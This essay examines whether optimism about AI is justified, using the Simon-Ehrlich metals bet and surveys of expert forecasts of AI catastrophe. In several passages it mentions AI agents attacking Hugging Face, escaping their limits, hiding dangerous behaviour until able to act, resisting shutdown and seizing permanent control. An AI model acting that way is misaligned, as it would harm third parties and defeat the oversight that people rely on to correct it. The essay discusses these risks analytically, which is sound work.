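Much of the credit belongs to people who set out to grow more food. In the 1940s the plant breeder Norman Borlaug began developing high-yield wheat in Mexico, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation and help from the Mexican government. India and Pakistan imported the seed in the 1960s, and India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. This was the start of the Green Revolution, and it was already working when Ehrlich dismissed crash programmes.

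But the Green Revolution is weak evidence that markets would have prevented famine by themselves. Hungry people with no money can't bid up the price of grain, so their hunger gives farmers little reason to grow more. Borlaug himself said in 1970 that his work had won only a breathing space. Ehrlich similarly wrote, in a longer version of his forecast quoted in Libertad Digital's *Muere Paul Ehrlich, el profeta del apocalipsis medioambiental* (2026), that ambitious food programmes could save many lives but would only postpone the disaster unless population control also succeeded.

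### The terms of the bet

Simon let Ehrlich choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away. If a growing population was using up the earth's resources, their prices should rise. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later, the two sides would price the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more than $1,000, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

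The world's population grew by more than 800 million during those ten years, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket's real price had fallen by about 58%.

Annual average prices show a smaller fall. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) reports that, by this measure, tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by about 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly. Simon still wins, but nickel and chromium would have cost more than in 1980 if the bet had ended a year earlier.

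### How a shortage can correct itself

Simon had a specific reason to expect lower prices. Simon, in *Resources and Population* (1996), describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. More people with higher incomes want more copper, for example.
2. The price of copper rises.
3. Buyers use less and recycle more, while mining companies and inventors see a chance to profit from new deposits or substitutes.
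4. Most of these efforts fail, but some succeed.
5. The price comes down again, and people keep what they have learned.

A substitute doesn't have to resemble what it replaces. Telephone companies wanted a way to carry calls, and glass fibre turned out to do that better than copper wire.

Simon also claimed that a shortage eventually leaves people better off than if it had never happened. In his book *The Ultimate Resource*, he says there is no physical or economic reason why this process can't go on forever. But his optimism was conditional. People must be free to try new ideas, able to keep what they earn from them, and required to pay for the costs they impose on others. In a passage on the free-market energy blog MasterResource, he writes that people "will probably overcome" their problems if the social and economic system gives them the opportunity.

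### Was Simon right or lucky?

According to *The Simon-Ehrlich Wager* (2005), Simon said after the bet that he had claimed only to be more likely to win than lose over any ten years, and even more likely to win over longer periods. Even that was too confident, judging by *Luck or skill*, in which Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) calculated who would have won the same bet in other periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year bets and 59.5% of the 84 bets that lasted 25 years. The actual bet ran from 1980 to 1990, which was among the 15 worst ten-year periods for him.

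The price of tin also fell partly because the International Tin Council collapsed in 1985, which had little to do with how much tin was in the ground. Wellmer and Kürsten (1992) show that the council had managed international agreements that kept the price high until then. Ehrlich had therefore bought near the top of a market that governments were keeping high. Simon could reply that the high price had already reduced demand for tin, as he would have predicted.

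In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski simulated many possible paths for metal prices. Simon won only 37% of the simulated bets, according to an economics blog's summary, *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022).

These results don't show that metals were running out. The historical periods overlap, so a single price boom can win Ehrlich many of the 99 bets. The terms also favoured him. If one metal doubled in price and another halved, he gained $200 on the first and lost only $100 on the second. Large swings in both directions could therefore earn him money even if metals didn't tend to become more expensive.

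Over the long run, the evidence favours Simon. Our World in Data finds that the real prices of the five metals have changed little since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Such growth without a lasting rise in price would be hard to explain if the metals were close to running out.

Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy make a stronger claim for Simon in HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*. They measure how long an American blue-collar worker has to work to buy the basket of metals. That time fell 87% between 1900 and 2019, and by this measure Simon would have won 54% of the ten-year bets. But the time fell mainly because hourly pay rose about 236-fold, while the basket's price in dollars rose about 30-fold. Workers benefit greatly from being able to afford far more metal, but the work time could fall even if metal were becoming harder to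 find.

Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects to using prices at all, because they reflect each resource's scarcity relative to the others. If all resources became scarcer together, their relative prices might hardly change. Simon thought the cost of the services a resource provides, such as carrying electricity, was what mattered, and prices are a reasonable guide to that cost.

Simon was lucky to win that decade so easily, but he was probably right that scarcity wouldn't make these metals steadily more expensive.

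### What made the forecast testable

Simon's optimism was unusually easy to test. He named the mechanism that would correct a shortage, so critics could look for the substitutes and new supplies he predicted. The bet had an end date, after which neither man could say his prediction merely needed more time. They had agreed on a measure, and the loser had to acknowledge the result at least by writing a cheque. In 1997, Simon himself paid up early on another bet when he expected to lose. He had bet a forestry professor $1,000 that timber would become cheaper over five years.

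Ehrlich didn't change his mind after losing. According to an article by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, he said that the bet meant nothing, that metal prices would still rise eventually, and that he worried more about the planet's declining ability to absorb damage. He had a point about using metal prices as the measure, because we can learn very little about famine or the climate from the price of tungsten.

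Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends between 1994 and 2004, including atmospheric carbon dioxide, tropical forest area and the number of species (Legal Planet, *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet*, 2026). Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare itself and thought these trends were too indirect. In *Care to Wager Again*, Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak later checked the trends and found that Simon would have lost on 11 of the 15.

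Some of the trends moved in Simon's favor after the bet would have ended. For instance, the world grew less rice per person in 2004 than in 1994, but about 6% more by 2016–2018. Carbon dioxide, however, kept rising.

### Would harms from AI correct themselves?

Some would. If an AI agent keeps deleting customers' files, they will switch to a competitor, so its developer has a strong reason to fix the fault. Engineers can also use lessons from one failure to improve the next model. An optimist could add that Simon's "ultimate resource" was human ingenuity, and that AI would give the world far more of something like it.

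Simon's reasoning makes that less reassuring for workers. He argued that rising wages showed people were becoming scarcer in the economic sense, even as their numbers grew. If AI becomes a cheap substitute for human thought, the mechanism that lowered metal prices could also lower wages.

His mechanism also takes time to work. When tin becomes expensive, manufacturers usually have months or years to find a substitute. But if losses from a new kind of AI fraud doubled every four months, and a government took two years to pass and enforce a law against it, the losses would be 64 times as large by the time the law took effect.

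The mechanism works badly when the harm falls on other people, as Simon's condition about paying for costs implies. A manufacturer pays for the copper it uses, but its carbon dioxide mostly harms others, so it has much less reason to cut its emissions. Sulphur dioxide pollution in East Asia began to fall in the mid-2000s, largely because governments required power stations to clean their smoke. AI developers can harm others too, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

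Irreversible harm is the most serious problem. Simon wrote that many of the inventors and entrepreneurs who look for solutions "fail, at cost to themselves". Such trial and error is a good way to make progress because each failure is small and others can learn from it. An AI system that permanently took control, or helped someone release a virus that killed most of humanity, would leave nobody able to try again. There might also be no warning like a rising price, since a dangerous model could behave well until it was able to do serious damage.

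Simon's case therefore supports optimism about AI faults that people notice quickly, can undo, and have a reason to fix. It gives much less support to the claim that AI will turn out well overall, because a single fault of another kind could prevent that.

### Choosing the comparison

A critic of AI optimism could list failed promises, such as electricity too cheap to meter, trade that would end war, and an internet that no dictator could control. An optimist could answer with false alarms, such as the famines Ehrlich predicted and the 1970 claim by S. Dillon Ripley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, that at least three-quarters of animal species would be extinct by 1995.

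DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, recalls an even more precise example. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a curve to past population figures. It was roughly

population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)

This gives about 2.7 billion people for 1960, close to the actual 3 billion. But it gives 179 billion with one year left and an infinite population on the last day. The world had about 8.3 billion people when that day arrived. The date was partly a joke, but it shows what can happen when someone extends an accelerating trend without asking what might slow it.

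A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to a new one. AI belongs to several. It is a new technology, and most new technologies have been good for people. It is the subject of a public scare, and many public scares have been exaggerated. It might also become a much more capable group that meets a less capable one, and such meetings have often gone badly for the weaker side. Choosing one of these classes can settle the forecast before the forecaster looks at any evidence about AI.

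Counting every warning, not only the false ones, would help, but some are hard to classify. *The Ultimate Resource* mentions the ozone layer in a list of resource and environmental scares. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out. The worst damage never happened, so the warning can look like a false alarm even though it was correct.

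Suppose that out of 100 warnings, 80 are false, 15 are correct and people act on them in time, and 5 are correct but people ignore them. Someone who ignores the next warning has a 20% chance of disaster, because 20 of the 100 warnings are correct. Counting only the 5 that end in disaster would make it seem that warnings are wrong 95% of the time.

When a reader asked whether doomsayers had helped improve the environment, Simon agreed that people who warn of real trouble help. But he knew of no evidence that false warnings did more good than harm, and they can do a lot of harm. Ehrlich wanted population control in the United States "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". According to Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Ehrlich also wanted the US to send helicopters and surgical instruments for a campaign of forced sterilization in India.

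A comparison is more useful when the dangers work in similar ways than when the predictions merely sound alike. Metals are a reasonable comparison for a flaw that annoys paying customers, but air pollution is a closer one for a harm that falls on outsiders. We can learn little from either about a machine that could resist being switched off.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Historical comparisons have a further problem when the possible outcome is human extinction. Simon argued that people must tend to create more than they use, since otherwise "the species would have perished a long time ago". But any species that can write its own history has survived so far. More than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, and they left no written histories to compare with ours.

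After he lost, Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. The comparison is unfair as an argument about metals, because it assumes that a disaster is coming, which is what the two men disagreed about. But a long run of good results can't rule out a disaster that happens only once.

If humanity had faced a 50% risk of extinction in each of the past ten centuries, its chance of surviving all ten would have been about 0.1%. An outside observer who saw us survive would therefore have good reason to think the risk had been much lower. Philosophers disagree about whether we can reason the same way, because we could never have observed any other result. Even if we can, our survival is evidence about the dangers people faced in those centuries, which didn't include superintelligent AI.

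This difficulty doesn't apply to smaller disasters, which leave survivors and records. Investigators can count industrial accidents, epidemics and cases in which an AI agent escaped its limits, and study how close each came to being worse.

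## Optimism stated as odds and conditions

There are no past cases of superintelligence to learn from, so anyone estimating probabilities for AI's future has to rely on judgement. Several organizations have collected such estimates from AI researchers, other specialists and people with good forecasting records. Many respondents expect AI to do more good than harm, and many of the same people see a real chance of disaster.

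### What AI researchers expect

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. DailyAI (2024) reports that 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

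AI Impacts also asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who saw this version of the question. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) gives 5% as the mean, which makes the researchers sound less worried and more in agreement than they were.

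AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports a response rate of 10% and 1,580 usable responses. The median answer to the extinction question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them raise their answers by one step. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Respondents disagreed about what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

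Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it. Frightened researchers may also be more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that a worried minority didn't produce the result, but weak evidence that the number is right, because people who have thought little about a subject have little basis for saying 5% instead of 0.5%. AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

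Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%. In video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade admits its sample isn't representative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may have the opposite bias, by including too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

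Other surveys have asked simply whether AI's effect will be good. The Pew Research Center asked this about the United States over the next twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked the same question in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares AI practitioners' and the public's views on AI's long-term impact. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the publication Cybernews's small poll of 103 researchers.

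| Survey | Experts who expect a good effect | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | 56% | 17% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | 57.5% | 42% |
| *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 2026 | 33% | 10% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 48.5% | not asked |

In every survey that covered both groups, the experts were more hopeful than the public. They may know more, but people who expect good things from AI are also more likely to work on it. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If 57.5% of experts expect a good effect, each of them might be 95% sure or only 55%.

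### The odds of a catastrophe

Superforecasters are people who have excelled in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, AI experts and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table combines the conditional forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) with the overall medians in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

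| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, overall | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. But AI might progress slowly because it is hard to build, and that world could differ in many ways from one where people chose to slow down. The difference in risk between the two scenarios therefore doesn't measure how much a deliberate slowdown would help.

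The two groups had also disagreed in a tournament that the institute held in 2022, when experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2100 and superforecasters gave about 2%. Superforecasters have better records, but nobody has yet shown that skill on questions about next year's elections carries over to questions about the end of the century. On a LEAP question about a smaller disaster, superforecasters gave higher odds than experts. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public.

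Much of the apparent disagreement between surveys comes from how they define "catastrophe". IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by that date at 0.3%. The MIT study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe, while LEAP's question required more than 800 million deaths. People can therefore quote experts accurately in support of either alarm or reassurance.

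Even careful forecasters can get the wording wrong. An early LEAP report seemed to give a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. According to a correction in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say AI most resembled the rapid scenario. These forecasts differ because if everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

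### Forecasts that AI overtook

These groups have tended to underestimate AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, though both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had put the chance of that below 10%.

METR measures the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In spring 2026, when the best model could manage 1.5 hours, LEAP asked experts and members of the public what the figure would be by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, and the median member of the public expected 3. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

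*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) notes that an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, was announced in September 2026. An announcement isn't a verified proof, but this one clearly came sooner than most forecasters had expected.

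The AI researchers have also kept moving their dates in one direction. In 2016 they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. By the survey of December 2024, the date was 2042. A well-calibrated forecaster should revise up about as often as down, so a long run of revisions the same way suggests that the earlier forecasts were too slow. (The date depends heavily on the question, though. When AI Impacts asked when AI could automate every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, the answer was 2098.)

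Underestimating progress doesn't make someone too pessimistic about the result. LEAP's experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe several times more likely. If progress is faster than they expected, then by their own reasoning their overall odds of a catastrophe are probably too low, and their estimates of the benefits may be too.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is very hopeful about AI but does not promise that it will go well. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what powerful AI might do if everything goes right. He thought it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He also listed things that would slow it down, such as the time needed for experiments on living creatures.

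Amodei's confidence varied with the subject. He was most hopeful about health and less sure that the gains would reach poor countries. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace, because it can help both sides in a conflict. When Barlow and Clinton predicted what the internet would do, they did not allow for opponents using it too.

The essay's condition is that people manage the risks, and by September 2026 Amodei was asking the industry to slow down so that they could. This is consistent with the earlier essay, because a forecast of what happens if people manage the risks can stay the same while the forecaster becomes more worried that they won't. But like Altman, Amodei didn't say in that essay how likely people were to meet his condition. His later estimate of a 25% chance of a very bad outcome is more useful.

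Amodei also has a lot of money at stake. The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A hopeful essay can attract investors, and a warning can protect a company if investors later sue. Slowing down would cost Anthropic revenue, so his call for it goes against his interest, at least if the company follows through. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models that same month. Irving told Reuters that the companies' idea of pacing the frontier was "don't speed up a lot".

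### Nielsen on power

Even if people learn to control AI, a good outcome may depend on who uses it and for what. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote a book on neural networks, argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that the main issue is how much power a superintelligence gives its user or itself. A perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage if it worked for a doomsday cult. Nielsen considered giving up technical work because of such worries.

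Nielsen is most concerned about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group with an ordinary education could follow to cause a catastrophe, for example by making a pandemic virus. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but he expects people to discover some if science continues under present institutions, and he thinks superintelligence would make this happen sooner.

Whether a recipe leads to ruin can depend on what people have done beforehand. A virus that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. The order of inventions matters too, since a missile shield is much more useful if it arrives before the missiles. Nielsen's optimism therefore depends on people developing enough safety to match the new power, and the only defence against some recipes might be not to discover them.

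Nielsen admits that his view is hard to prove. If a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take a superintelligence. People are also reluctant to publish such routes, and a convincing enough warning might lead people to prevent the disaster. These points are fair, but they could also shield a mistaken fear from contrary evidence.

He suspects the disagreement arises because physicists and chemists learn to expect hidden possibilities in nature, while economists learn to expect scarcity and limits. He doesn't attribute it to wishful thinking. A forecaster could therefore ask someone from the other kind of discipline to look for mistakes in the forecast.

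### Eight purple whales

Confident pessimists should face the same tests. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Some readers respond that optimists and pessimists are both relying on stories, and that the truth is probably somewhere in between.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. A writer could invent hundreds of stories that end this way, but the prediction is still very unlikely to come true because it is so specific. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a future in which superintelligence leaves people alive and well is similarly specific. In their view,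 researchers will probably succeed in building AI far smarter than people but can't choose with any precision what it aims for, and most of the things it could aim for are bad for us.

A prediction isn't right just because it falls between two opposing ones. If one person says that a bridge will hold and another says that it will collapse, an engineer should examine the bridge instead of choosing a position halfway between theirs.

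But a specific outcome can be likely if something steers towards it. Thermostats keep most offices within a few degrees of 21°C, a tiny part of the physically possible range. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this principle, since they say a narrow outcome won't happen unless the dominant forces in the world are trying to achieve it. An optimist can answer that many forces push towards a good outcome. Developers train models to be helpful, customers abandon products that harm them, governments make laws, and models start by learning from human writing. People would also be glad of many futures, so a good outcome may be less specific than eight purple whales.

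The disagreement is then about how well this steering works and whether it would still work on a system smarter than the people doing the steering. Present models mostly do what people ask, which is more than a random choice of goals would give. But the attack on Hugging Face shows that training can also produce behavior far from what was intended, and counting possible futures can't establish how often that will happen.

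Yudkowsky and Soares pass some of the tests. Their forecast has a clear condition, stated in the book's title, and they think that humanity could stop in time and might eventually build superintelligence safely. They do worse on other tests, because on the web page they give no date or probability and don't say what would change their minds. They also write that their answers to different objections "all echo each other". Relying on one theory for every answer is a warning sign in pessimists as well as optimists, though answers based on a correct theory would also echo each other.

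### Ways to check a hopeful forecast

Telling people to be objective doesn't seem to help much. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. Participants told to be as fair as possible still favoured the study they agreed with. The bias largely disappeared among those told to consider the opposite, which meant asking themselves at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had come out on the other side. Someone who cites farm workers as proof that AI will create jobs could ask what they would say if those workers had stayed unemployed.

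The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people think of more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain, but they didn't test whether the reasons were right. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for handling a flu epidemic more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence isn't always more accurate, but it is probably an improvement for someone who started at 100%. Pessimists can reverse the exercise by imagining that it is 2050 and AI has gone well, then explaining how.

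Forecasters can also name in advance what would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 people work on this together. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most. Neither group changed its views much during the project, and they expected one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the gap. But they found that they disagreed less about the longer run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

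The best evidence that people can learn to forecast more accurately comes from geopolitical tournaments. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training in probability improved people's accuracy by 6 to 11% over four years of competition. The participants got regular feedback on their forecasts, which forecasters of superintelligence don't get.

### Rewriting "AI will bring abundance to everyone"

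This forecast can't fail as it stands. It has no date, no measure of abundance and no condition. An optimist could replace it with four forecasts that roughly follow the premises about arrival, control, distribution and value:

| If this happens | Then this will happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030, most LEAP panelists say that AI matches the rapid scenario | US output per hour grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2031 to 2035 | US Bureau of Labor Statistics |
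| By the end of 2028, the US, UK or EU restricts the first release of an AI system on safety grounds | No AI-driven event kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2035 | Judges whom both sides choose now |
| The productivity forecast comes true | Fewer than 5% of the world's people live on less than $3 a day in 2040 | World Bank |
| The poverty forecast comes true | In most countries, the poorest fifth rate their lives at least half a point higher in 2040 than in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Gallup World Poll |

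American output per hour has grown by about 2% a year since the Second World War, so 4% would be a boom. About one person in ten now lives below the World Bank's $3-a-day line, which is adjusted for local prices. Someone living on $4 a day does not live in abundance, so a bolder optimist should choose a higher line. The last forecast can't prove that the future is good, because people may disagree about whether satisfaction is what matters, but it does stop the optimist from choosing a flattering measure afterwards.

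Forecasts have to be worded exactly. On 12 June 2026, shortly after LEAP's survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count as restricting a release, because the models were already out. Without a rule set beforehand, each side could have claimed to be right.

Each forecast also needs a probability. LEAP's experts provide a starting point for the one about harm. They gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and even odds that it would come by 2035 if it came at all. That implies about a 31% chance by 2035 and a 69% chance of no event by then. An optimist might put the chance of no event at 80% if a government restricts a release and 70% if none does. The forecaster should say whether these figures allow for the possibility that governments act only because AI has already become dangerous.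 Someone who thinks safety is inevitable would have to give close to 100% in both cases.
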